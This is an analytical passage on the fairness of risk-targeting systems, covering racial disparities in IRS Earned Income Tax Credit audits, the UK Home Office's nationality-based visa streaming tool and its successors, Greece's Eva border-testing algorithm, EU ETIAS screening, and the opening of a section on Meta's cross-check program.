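A 2021 review had already found disproportionately many EITC audits in five southern states, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general for the IRS. But measuring a racial gap required access to individual returns. After a 2021 executive order told federal agencies to assess racial equity, Treasury economists let Stanford researchers analyse anonymised tax data (Stanford HAI, 2023). The IRS also showed members of the team how it selects returns,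 but restricted what they could publish about it.

### Estimating race from names and neighbourhoods

Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from a first name, a surname and a census block group. They took the racial distribution of first names from mortgage applications, and the distributions of surnames and neighbourhoods from census data. The method starts with the share of Black people in the population and updates it with each clue by Bayes' rule:

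odds of being Black = population odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio is how common a clue is among Black people divided by how common it is among others. Suppose 12% of the population is Black, which gives odds of 12 to 88, or 0.136. If a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood four times as common, the odds become 0.136 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 3.27, a probability of about 77%.

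Multiplying the ratios assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. This is probably false, because families with similar names often live near each other. When they do, the method counts the same evidence twice. To see how much this mattered, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where most voters state their race. The estimated probabilities were close to the true shares, though a little too low for EITC claimants. Neither correcting them nor estimating race from neighbourhood alone changed the results much.

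### Why the estimates need bounds

Even accurate probabilities of each taxpayer's race can give the wrong audit gap between Black and non-Black taxpayers. The natural approach, which Elzayn and colleagues call the probabilistic estimator, is to split each person between the groups and then calculate each group's audit rate. A taxpayer with a 77% probability of being Black counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. Their linear estimator instead fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black, and takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%.

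An invented example with two neighbourhoods shows how both go wrong.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Black taxpayers | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Audits of Black taxpayers | 320 (4%) | 60 (3%) |
| Audits of non-Black taxpayers | 40 (2%) | 80 (1%) |
| All audits | 360 | 140 |

The researcher knows that Northside is 80% Black and Southside is 20% Black, and sees only the bottom row of audits. The probabilistic estimator assigns 20% of Northside's audits, or 72, to its non-Black residents, who actually had 40. It doesn't account for the IRS auditing Black residents more often than their non-Black neighbours, so it understates the gap in audit rates.

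The audit rate rises from 1.4% to 3.6% as the Black share rises by 60 percentage points, so the linear estimator gives a rise of 3.67 points between a share of 0% and a share of 100%. This attributes the whole difference between the neighbourhoods to race. People of either race are audited more often in Northside, perhaps because incomes there are lower, so the estimate is too high.

| | Black audit rate | Non-Black audit rate | Gap in percentage points |
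|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic estimator | 3.16% | 1.84% | 1.32 |
| Truth | 3.80% | 1.20% | 2.60 |
| Linear estimator | 4.33% | 0.67% | 3.67 |

Elzayn and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Let D be the true gap, Y whether a person has an audit (1 or 0), B whether the person is Black (1 or 0) and b the estimated probability of being Black. In a large sample, the two estimates approach:

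probabilistic estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The covariance in the upper formula is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability, Black taxpayers are audited more often. The covariance in the lower formula is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability are audited more often. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. If both were negative, the upper and lower bounds would switch, and if the signs differed, the two estimates would not bound the gap.

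The bounds depend on the signs of two covariances, which tax records alone cannot establish. The researchers tested them using North Carolina voter records, which contain both actual race and the information used to guess it. Both covariances were positive among all taxpayers and among EITC claimants. Among people who did not claim the credit, the researchers could not confirm the upper bound. Voter records from six other states gave similar results, although far fewer taxpayers matched those records.

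### Where the gap arises

On the real data, the probabilistic estimator gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear estimator gives a gap of 1.34 points. The researchers found comparable gaps for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants of any race more often, but this explains only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates. Among claimants alone, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Fortune (2024) reported that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but were the subject of 43% of EITC audits. The difference in audit rates among claimants accounts for 70% to 73% of the overall gap in the researchers' main calculation, though other reasonable ways of dividing the gap give 32% to 83%.

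The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed dependents. In this group, the audit rate was more than four percentage points higher for Black men than for other men. Nearly all of the disparity came from audits by mail, and the IRS chose Black and non-Black taxpayers for in-person audits at roughly similar rates.

### Random audits as a measure of the truth

A higher audit rate could reflect more underreporting. Ordinary audits cannot show whether it does because of the selective labels problem. But the IRS's National Research Program audits a random sample of taxpayers each year, examining each return almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and weighted them to represent all taxpayers.

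The first comparison was between people who underreported similar amounts. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of Black claimants, and random audits show that 10% of all Black claimants underreport by between $2,000 and $3,000. If 12% of audited Black claimants fall in that range, the audit rate for Black claimants in that range is 3% × 12 / 10, or 3.6%. The same calculation gives the rate for non-Black claimants. In the real data, Black claimants tended to underreport more, but they had a higher audit rate than non-Black claimants at every level of underreporting.

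The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, describes compliant taxpayers chosen for random audits as "guinea pigs" who spend time and money helping the agency do its job better.

The random audits also miss some violations. According to GAO, the spending watchdog of the US Congress, the IRS adjusts for these, which raises its estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. Elzayn and colleagues argue that the missed violations are concentrated among people with very high incomes, and would distort their comparison only if they differed by race. A hidden cash business is probably harder to detect than a claimed child who lives elsewhere, so the random audits may especially understate underreporting by business owners.

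### What different goals would select

Elzayn and colleagues then treated the randomly audited EITC returns as if they were the whole population and tested different rules for choosing 1.45% of them, the actual audit rate for claimants. The goal was to find either the most underreported tax of any kind or the most wrongly claimed credits. Some rules ranked returns by what the random audits had found, which no agency could know in advance. Others ranked them by a prediction of those findings, made from information available to the IRS using a random forest, a model built from many decision trees.

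| How returns were chosen | Black audit rate | Non-Black audit rate | Average underreporting per chosen return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Total tax, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Total tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Wrongly claimed credits, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Wrongly claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

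The direction of the racial disparity depends on what the audits are meant to find. If the IRS knew exactly what each taxpayer had misreported, choosing audits based on total underreported tax would make the audit rate for Black taxpayers 0.89 percentage points lower than the rate for non-Black taxpayers. Choosing them based on wrongly claimed credits would make it 1.08 percentage points higher.

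Choosing returns by total unpaid tax selects different people than choosing them by wrongly claimed credits, because claimants misreport different things. Some run businesses and hide so much income that they appear poor enough to qualify for the EITC. They owe by far the most, and they are disproportionately non-Black. If the IRS knew exactly what each return misreported, 86% of the returns it chose for total unpaid tax would have underreported business income, compared with 27% of those it chose for wrongly claimed credits.

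Most wrongly claimed credits involve children. The random audits found an ineligible dependent on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. Family structure probably explains part of this difference, because someone who lives with an unmarried partner and helps support the partner's child cannot claim that child. A credit has a maximum, so wrongly claiming a child can never cost the government as much as hiding a large income.

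The evidence that the IRS was looking for wrongly claimed credits is indirect but good. Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who do not qualify for credits. The simulated rule that predicted wrongly claimed credits also produced a gap of 1.75 points, close to the 1.96 points in the real audits.

Black claimants did make more errors of the kind the IRS was looking for, so a defender of the agency could call this ordinary risk targeting. But the general rule is to report one's taxes correctly, and the IRS was passing over people who broke that rule more seriously on the same form. Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress does not require the IRS to put wrongly claimed credits ahead of other violations. Congress does push it in that direction by requiring agencies to measure improper payments. Bryant and Huang, in *New Evidence on Racial Disparities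 in IRS Audit Selection*, argue that such reporting requirements draw far more attention to refundable credits than to much larger sources of unpaid tax.

### Prediction errors and unanswered letters

Prediction error has a smaller effect than the goal. When the goal was to find wrongly claimed credits, replacing perfect knowledge with predictions widened the gap against Black taxpayers from 1.08 to 1.75 points. Predictions also widened the gap when the goal was total tax, from −0.89 to −1.26 points, but that gap was against non-Black taxpayers.

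Missing records are a likely cause of the errors about credits. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is a child's parent, and the father's details are missing much more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. This fits the very large gap for unmarried men with dependents. TIGTA reports that the IRS has since filled in many of the missing Social Security numbers for parents with help from the Social Security Administration, but mainly for mothers.

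GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) identifies another problem with how the IRS judges its audit selections. The agency's main measure is the "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave the tax bill unchanged, which is roughly the opposite of a hit rate. But when a claimant does not answer the letter, the IRS disallows the claim and counts the audit as a change. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. Because the IRS uses past results to plan future audits, it could end up auditing the kinds of people who don't answer letters and counting those audits as successes. The DWP's hit rates may have the same weakness. GAO also found that some of the Dependent Database's risk scores differ by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001.

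### The cost of changing the goal

Audits about children are cheap, which gives the IRS a practical reason to prefer them. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370 in examiners' time, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Switching the predicted rule from credits to total tax would raise the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and the average cost of an audit from roughly $33 to $345.

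The IRS would still find about $4,200 more underreporting per audit, far more than the extra cost. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that reducing the disparity need not conflict with efficient enforcement. That is convincing if the IRS can spend more. On a fixed budget, however, each audit chosen for total tax would replace about ten chosen for wrongly claimed credits. By the averages in the table, the IRS would find about $10,000 in underreporting from the one audit, compared with about $60,000 from the ten.

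The real difference is probably smaller, because an agency doing fewer audits would choose only the most promising returns, and a $23 audit by post would not find everything that the intensive random audits found. Even so, choosing between the goals is harder for an agency short of money than it appears from a comparison at equal numbers of audits.

An intermediate option is to use the total-tax goal but keep the share of business returns among the audits fixed. When the researchers tried this, it selected more Black taxpayers than the unrestricted version did, but fewer than the credit rules or the IRS's actual audits did. The IRS could also make business audits cheaper by conducting more of them by mail.

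The cost comparison changes again when it includes taxpayers who don't claim the credit. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth by income yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. On those figures, moving money from low-income audits to high-income ones would raise revenue.

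### The IRS's response

The IRS accepted the main finding within months. In May 2023, then-commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the Senate Finance Committee that initial internal research supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than expected from their share of the population. He stressed that the agency did not and would not consider race when selecting cases.

That September the IRS (2023) confirmed the study's general findings and promised to conduct substantially fewer audits by mail about refundable credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it planned to test two other ways of selecting returns. It also said that dishonest tax preparers disproportionately serve low-income and minority clients, which may lead to more audits of those clients.

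The internal research is not fully independent confirmation of the disparity because it also estimated race, as the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity (2024) notes. A working paper by Derby and colleagues, cited by Elzayn and colleagues, provides better support. It found the disparity in a national sample of people living in tax-subsidised apartments.

The IRS did cut EITC audits as promised. TIGTA counted 183,607 new ones in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53%. Fewer audits narrow the gap in percentage points but do not make selection more even. If the IRS had cut the 2014 audits by 53% across the board, the probabilistic estimate of the audit rate would have fallen from 3.00% to about 1.41% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to about 0.49% for other claimants, so Black claimants would still have been audited 2.9 times as often as others. The division that handles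 most EITC audits also started 160,107 audits of other kinds in 2024, up from 64,526 in 2023, so its total hardly changed.

Changes to selection matter more for the ratio. The IRS largely replaced its old scoring model in 2024, and its two pilots use machine learning:

- One looks for errors in credit claims of all kinds and would replace the existing rules and filters. The IRS expected to start it in fiscal year 2025 and to have results about a year later.
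- The other looks for wrongly claimed business expenses on returns that also claim refundable credits, and audits them by post. It began in August 2024 and tests the approach that Elzayn and colleagues recommended.

In its May 2025 report, TIGTA found that the IRS had set no goal for reducing the disparity and so could not tell whether it had succeeded. Officials told the inspectors that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, whatever their demographic group. This standard is clear, and comparing audit rates at equal levels of underreporting could show whether the IRS meets it. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of people selected for audit every year. It had promised in 2023 to publish the results of the pilots, but does not appear to have done so.

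GAO made six recommendations, including that the IRS exclude unanswered letters when it calculates the no-change rate. The IRS accepted all six, but GAO still listed them as open after the IRS's January 2025 updates.

### Audits since the staff cuts

The IRS workforce then fell from about 103,000 in January 2025 to 77,000 in May, according to TIGTA (2025). The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports the inspector general's finding that the agency started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025. The division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new audits from March to September.

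The number of completed audits barely shows this change, because many audits that finished in 2025 had started earlier. The IRS's *SOI Tax Stats* gives 497,621 for fiscal year 2025, only slightly below the 505,514 that the IRS (2025) reported for the year before.

The cuts could undo some of the shift away from credits, since automated letters need few staff and business audits need many. Pressure to police credits is also growing. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. By comparison, the tax news site Taxgirl (2026) gives an official estimate that underreporting of all kinds loses $539 billion in tax. In September 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) found that audits still fell overwhelmingly on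 the richest and poorest taxpayers. None of these reports breaks audits down by race, so they don't show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

Audit selection is also becoming harder for outsiders to examine. GAO (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. The IRS left 65 of them out of its public reports because they were either too sensitive or exempt as research and development.

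AI may also change the random audits that made the 2014 analysis possible. GAO reported in 2024 that the IRS was testing the use of AI to choose returns for the National Research Program, to get more information from each audit. The results can still represent all taxpayers if every return keeps a known chance of selection and researchers weight them accordingly.

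## Border screening by nationality in the UK and Greece

The IRS and the DWP did not use race or nationality to choose whom to check, but two border systems used a person's country directly. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office sorted visa applications with a "streaming tool" that took nationality into account. In the summer of 2020, Greece used an algorithm called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test for Covid-19, mainly by where they came from. The systems differed most in what counted as evidence of risk and in whether new evidence could clear a country of suspicion.

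### Three ratings for visa applications

Applicants for a British visa filled in an online form, gave their fingerprints and sent supporting documents. A clerk entered the details, the tool rated the application green, amber or red, and an officer decided whether to grant the visa. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), who monitors the Home Office's border work, examined the process in 2017. According to the inspection report, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, the tool was a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that led to a rating. Green meant low risk, amber meant limited or balanced evidence, and red meant that refusal was more likely.

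The rating determined how much time an officer could spend on an application. The table shows the Croydon office's daily targets for visit visas and the decisions the office made in January and February 2017.

| Rating | Target decisions per officer per day | Applications | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 13,560 | 96.4% |
| Amber | 35 | 3,662 | 81.1% |
| Red | 25 | 6,421 | 48.6% |

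In a seven-hour day, these targets allow less than six minutes for a green application and about 17 minutes for a red one. Officers could give amber and red applications extra checks, such as verifying documents, telephoning employers or interviewing sponsors in Britain.

The gap in grant rates does not prove that the ratings influenced decisions. If the tool worked, red applications were weaker on average, and officers who had never seen the rating would also have refused more of them. But ICIBI had reasons to suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. When inspectors disputed certain decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them.

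The review process also gave officers a reason to follow the rating. Managers had to approve decisions that departed from it, but not decisions that agreed with it, so granting a red application usually made more work for a manager than refusing it. Croydon had only five of these managers, and officers there departed from the green and red ratings more than 3,600 times in two months.

Officers did not follow the ratings mechanically. For people applying to settle in Britain, Croydon granted 72% of red applications and 63% of amber ones, though these percentages could come from as few as 18 red and 8 amber cases. Bolt (2020), then the chief inspector, was confident in *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme* that officers did not automatically refuse red applications. He was less sure that they assessed green ones individually, because Croydon granted 99.5% of them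 and had little capacity for quality control. If his doubt was justified, the tool may have let through weak applications from favoured groups as well as making approval harder for others.

Unlike the DWP's caseworkers, visa officers knew the rating from the start. The Home Office could have measured the influence of the ratings by giving a sample of applications to a second officer who did not know the ratings.

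### How refusals kept nationalities on the list

British equality law treats nationality as part of race, but it lets a minister authorise closer examination of visa applications from particular nationalities. The Home Office kept a secret list of these nationalities. In its 2020 reply to Bolt, the Home Office said the tool combined the list with other criteria, including intelligence data and local risks.

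UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) gives a different account, in which a listed nationality automatically led to a red rating. Other nationalities could still count towards an amber or red rating. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the Home Office did not reveal how the tool weighed its criteria.

The Home Office could list a nationality that it associated with many "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstaying a visa or working illegally. Applications from listed nationalities got more red ratings, officers refused red applications more often, and those refusals helped to keep the nationalities on the list. At Croydon, red applications made up 27% of visit applications in early 2017 but 74% of refusals.

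Suppose officers would refuse 10% of applicants from each of two countries if they examined everyone the same way. If a red rating raises the refusal rate for one country to 15%, that country will have 50% more adverse events per applicant than the other, and its rating will seem justified.

The feedback loop resembles the one in predictive policing, but a patrol officer has to find a crime before the record changes, while a visa officer could add an adverse event simply by doubting an applicant. Nobody could then check whether the doubt was justified because of the selective labels problem: when a person is refused a visa, there is no way to observe whether they would have gone home on time.

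The Home Office could have partly checked the ratings by comparing how often red and green applicants overstayed, since nearly half of red applicants at Croydon got a visa. Similar rates would have suggested that the ratings overstated the risk, although the rates could also have been similar because officers had refused the riskiest red applicants. Counting only overstaying and other breaches as adverse events would have weakened the feedback loop more directly.

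### The legal challenge and the withdrawal

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful. Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology and law, supported the claim. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), JCWI's barristers argued that the tool directly discriminated by race, in breach of sections 13 and 29 of the Equality Act 2010. They also argued that it was irrational because of the feedback loop, and that it encouraged confirmation bias. UK Human Rights Blog reports that Foxglove also said the Home Office had not carried out a required data protection assessment.

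The Home Office's main legal defence was the minister's authorisation, which permitted "more rigorous examination" of listed nationalities. Foxglove answered that the ratings also affected whether people got visas, which the authorisation did not cover. Much of the case therefore depended on whether the ratings influenced officers' decisions, which nobody had tested directly.

Foxglove pointed to the difference in grant rates, but the figures in UK Human Rights Blog exaggerate it by comparing 99.5% for green applications, from Bolt's later inspection, with 48.59% for red ones, from 2017. The blog also reports that inspectors found the tool was a "de facto decision-making tool", but Bolt describes the 2017 finding as a concern that it was becoming one, which the Home Office strongly rebutted.

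On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. Until the new system was ready, officials would sort applications without regard to nationality. The redesign would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, and the Home Office promised to assess the new system's effects on equality and data protection. The lawyers denied that the tool was discriminatory. BBC News' *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions* reported that the department also rejected Foxglove's description of it as "speedy boarding for white people".

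Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls this the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. JCWI got the practical result it wanted, but the Home Office withdrew the tool before a hearing, so no judge decided whether using nationality in this way broke the Equality Act, whether the loop made the system irrational or whether the ratings had influenced officers. Senior Home Office managers later told inspectors that the pandemic had reduced applications and given them a good opportunity to replace the tool.

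The case still brought out information that was hidden from applicants, who could not see the list or the reasons for their ratings. EIN, an immigration law information service, reported that the government had refused to explain the software, citing an exemption in freedom of information law. The Home Office had already acknowledged that it used a nationality list, and it confirmed to Foxglove in writing that nationality was a relevant factor. Foxglove also discovered the feedback loop, which outsiders could have identified only if they knew that refusals counted towards the list. The nationalities on the list and the weight of each factor remained secret.

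The Home Office had defended this secrecy by arguing that disclosure would help people manipulate the system and harm Britain's relations with other countries. In ICIBI's statement on his report, Bolt agreed that it was right to be wary of manipulation. The risk of manipulation is a good reason to hide details of fraud checks, but a weak one for hiding the nationality list, because few people can change their nationality to get a visa. The diplomatic reason is more plausible, but it is unrelated to catching people who break the rules.

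### How Greece estimated infection by origin

Greece wanted tourists to return in the summer of 2020 but could test only about a sixth of arriving households. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes how Eva, a reinforcement learning system, allocated the tests. Eva ran at all 40 entry points from 6 August to 1 November and processed about 42,000 forms a day in peak season.

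At least a day before arriving, each household submitted a form stating the country and region it was travelling from and the age and sex of the person filling it in. Eva then selected travellers to test, who isolated for a day or two until their results came back. Anyone who tested positive went into quarantine.

Only about two travellers in 1,000 tested positive, so raw percentages were unreliable for countries with few arrivals. A single infection among 50 people would give a rate of 2%, ten times the average. Eva dealt with this using empirical Bayes, a method that pulls estimates from small samples towards the average for similar countries:

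estimated prevalence = (α + positive tests) / (α + β + all tests)

α and β work like earlier test results, as if staff had already tested α + β people from the country and found α infected. The researchers calculated these numbers from all the countries under the same kind of travel restriction.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 499, which gives a starting estimate of 0.2%. One infection in 50 tests, a raw rate of 2%, raises the estimate only to 0.36% (2 / 550). If staff find 100 infections in 5,000 tests, the raw rate is the same, but the estimate rises to 1.84% (101 / 5,500) because there is much more evidence.

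Eva used only the latest 14 days of available results, so a country's estimate could fall as quickly as it rose. Each week, another model identified regions with more infection than the rest of their country, and Eva treated travellers from those regions as a separate group. The model could also have separated people by age or sex, but neither improved its predictions. Bastani and colleagues think this was because one person filled in the form for a whole household.

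### Tests for origins with few results

If Eva had tested only travellers from the places with the highest estimated infection rates, it would soon have had no recent results from anywhere else and could have missed a sudden outbreak in a country that had seemed safe. The IRS fills such gaps with random audits, but Eva directed its extra tests to the groups for which it had the least data.

Eva ranked groups by an index that combined estimated prevalence with uncertainty, so a group with few recent results could rank above one whose estimate was slightly higher but more certain. Results took up to two days, so Eva reduced a group's uncertainty as soon as it assigned a test, as if the expected result had already arrived. Without this step, the top group would have stayed at the top and kept receiving tests while results were pending.

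The researchers adjusted the system so that every group with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests every 14 days, which they considered roughly enough to distinguish a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. The distinction would still be fairly rough, since 500 tests would find an average of 2.5 infections at the higher rate and 0.5 at the lower, with about an 8% chance of finding none at the higher rate.

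Eva used some tests to learn about less familiar groups. After an initial surge in August, about 40% of tests went to travellers whom Eva would not have selected based on current estimates alone. This reduced the average estimated prevalence among the people tested by about 20%. Most of these additional tests went to groups with moderate risk, so they still found some infections.

### How many more infections Eva found

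Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers in peak season as the same number of random tests would have. Greece did not run the two methods side by side, so the researchers estimated the results of random testing from Eva's own tests. They used inverse propensity weighting, which adjusts the infections found in each group for how likely its members were to be tested. This invented example compares 1,000 tests under each method.

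| | Origin A | Origin B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share tested by Eva | 80% | 5% |
| Infections Eva found | 16 | 1 |
| Share tested at random | 20% | 20% |
| Infections random testing would find | 16 × 20 / 80 = 4 | 1 × 20 / 5 = 4 |

Eva finds 17 infections here, while random testing would find 8. The calculation works because Eva tested a random selection of people from every group. The tests Eva reserved for little-known origins therefore helped evaluate the system as well as update its estimates.

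In the real data, random testing would have found 54.1% as many infections as Eva, plus or minus 8.7 percentage points. Eva therefore probably found between 1.6 and 2.2 times as many infections as random testing would have. In October the ratio fell to 1.36, because fewer people arrived and staff could test 31% of them instead of 18%. Targeting helps less as the share of people tested grows, and it has no benefit when everyone is tested.

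*Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, acknowledges that random testing is a weak benchmark. It also compares Eva with rules that tested people according to their country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests. In peak season, Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections per test as these rules did. Models that used only the published figures were barely better than chance at identifying high-risk countries. One likely reason is that tourists were probably younger, wealthier and more willing to take risks than the people tested at home.

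The people who built Eva also evaluated it, and several of them advised the Greek government. But they published their code, along with data on arrivals and tests by country, so outsiders can check much of the analysis. The Home Office did not even publish its list of nationalities.

### Whether better information makes targeting fair

Bastani and colleagues measured how many infections Eva found, but not how fairly it treated travellers. Eva did avoid several faults of the British streaming tool. A laboratory test decided whether a traveller counted as infected, so an official's suspicion could not create evidence against a country. Old results expired, and new tests could show that a country had become safer. Unlike the British tool, Eva grouped people by where they had travelled from, which affects their exposure to a virus, rather than by nationality, which people keep wherever they live.

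The burden on uninfected travellers was nevertheless unequal. In the invented example, an uninfected person from origin A is 16 times as likely to be tested as one from origin B, although 98% of the people tested from A are uninfected. More accurate estimates do not remove this inequality, and could increase it if they reveal larger differences between countries. Testing capacity also affected who was tested. On one day, Eva allocated many tests to the group with the lowest estimated risk because those travellers arrived at a place with unusually large capacity.

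Greek officials also used Eva's estimates to decide which countries to put on a "grey list". Travellers from those countries needed a negative test before arriving, which cut their non-essential travel by an estimated 39%. Policymakers set no fixed threshold for listing a country because they wanted to consider other factors. Someone looking at Eva's estimates could therefore see that a country had a high infection rate, but not why officials had listed it and left out another with a similar rate.

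Targeting by origin is easiest to defend when current evidence shows a real difference in risk and the check is brief. By that standard, Eva's border tests were largely justified. A day or two of isolation is a burden, but an undetected infection could spread to many people. The streaming tool is much less justified, because its evidence included its own refusals and a mistaken refusal could prevent someone from travelling at all. People who think it is always wrong to burden someone because of the behaviour or infections of others from the same country would object to both systems.

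### British screening tools since 2020

The Home Office's first replacement for the streaming tool did not use nationality. Clerks checked four things about each applicant, including recent travel, steady employment and whether the trip would cost more than a tenth of their annual income. Applicants who met at least three conditions went to a junior officer as "non-complex" cases, and the rest went to a more senior one.

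Neal (2023) records in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that the Home Office began using nationality in visa screening again on 30 October 2021, less than 15 months after withdrawing the earlier system. Kapadia (2025) writes in *Immigration AI in 2025* that the Home Office had promised not to use nationality in replacement systems. BBC News reported a narrower promise, which covered only the period before the redesign.

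The new tool, the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), combined nationality with other traits in "risk profiles". When Neal inspected it, it used 41 profiles covering 21 nationalities to route applications to senior officers. Applications from four nationalities that the Home Office considered low risk went to junior officers on the basis of nationality alone. One profile covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visit visa at a particular centre. The justification was that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa.

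Inspectors concluded that CARS appeared to comply with equality law and that the Home Office had designed out the streaming tool's ethical problems. The second conclusion seems too generous. The new nationality list depended partly on how many people from a country had claimed asylum and partly on refusal rates under two immigration rules on false information and deception. This was narrower than counting all refusals, but closer scrutiny can still find more false documents. In one week, the Croydon team doing extra checks identified 80 to 100 forgeries. Random document checks across all nationalities would show whether forgery is more common among applicants from the listed countries.

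The new routing also affected how long people waited. Of the applications received worldwide on 1 November 2022, the Home Office decided 92% of non-complex ones within its 15-day standard, but 50% of complex ones. Applicants in both groups paid the same fee. The department's equality assessments nevertheless predicted minimal effects on service.

Officials also added rules of their own. At one centre, they had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, which the official guidance did not require. Neal could not establish a legal basis for this practice. An audit of the software would have missed it, but inspectors found it by visiting offices and talking to staff.

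Another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends enforcement action against people already in Britain. Kapadia cites *Guardian* reporting that IPIC covered about 41,000 people facing removal, and Privacy International research that its data include ethnicity. Officials can accept a recommendation with one click but must explain a rejection in writing. Like the old rule for red visa applications, this makes it easier to accept the tool's recommendation than to reject it.

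Britain now also restricts some visas openly by nationality. On 26 March 2026 it introduced a "visa brake" for people from Afghanistan, Cameroon, Myanmar and Sudan. The migration minister, Tapp (2026), justified it on the grounds that asylum claims from people who had arrived on visas or with other permission had nearly tripled in three years. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked how many claims by student visa holders from the four countries had succeeded, and complained that the statistics the Home Office cited did not show this. The question also applies to the CARS list, because a successful asylum claim comes from someone who needed protection and is poor evidence of abuse.

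Wonkhe's *The visa brake judgement sheds light on Home Office decision-making* reports that a judge dismissed challenges to the visa brake after a hearing in July 2026. She found the method of choosing the countries "within the range of reasonable methodologies". The case concerned an announced policy, so it did not settle whether the streaming tool's hidden ratings were lawful.

### Who may inspect the tools

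The Chief Inspector has much better access to British border systems than the public does. Neal's team obtained the active risk profiles, examined 100 applications and watched officers at work. But the published report omits the profiles' criteria, and an inspector can only recommend changes.

Inspections are also selective. ICIBI's *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK*, completed in 2026, was the inspectorate's first examination of how border officers refuse entry. The Home Office checked the report for factual accuracy before it went to the Home Secretary, who lays such reports before Parliament.

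The European Union scheduled its own screening system, a travel authorisation for visitors who do not need a visa called ETIAS, to start in the last quarter of 2026. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/1240, an algorithm compares each application with risk indicators that can combine nationality with age, sex, residence, education and occupation. The law forbids indicators based solely on age or sex, or on information that reveals race or religion. If an application matches an indicator, a national official must assess it individually and cannot refuse it automatically.

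The regulation could allow a feedback loop like the British one, because the statistics that may be used to define risks include unusually high rates of refused authorisations for particular groups of travellers. An independent Fundamental Rights Guidance Board reviews the effects of the screening rules but can only make recommendations. The European Data Protection Supervisor must ensure an audit of the system's data processing at least every three years, and can order EU bodies to stop processing personal data unlawfully.

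## Meta's special treatment of prominent users and large advertisers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, kept lists of accounts whose posts it was slower to act against. The Home Office, by contrast, kept a secret list of nationalities whose visa applications officers could examine more closely.

According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, the programme behind these lists began in 2013, and in October 2021 the lists included about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages. Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from leaked documents and from *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022 by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions independently.

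### How Meta normally acts on a post

Meta's software scans posts for violations, and users also report posts. If the software or a human reviewer decides that a post breaks a rule, Meta usually removes it or covers it with a warning screen. Most violations also count as strikes against the account. As strikes accumulate, Meta bans the account from posting for longer periods and eventually disables it.

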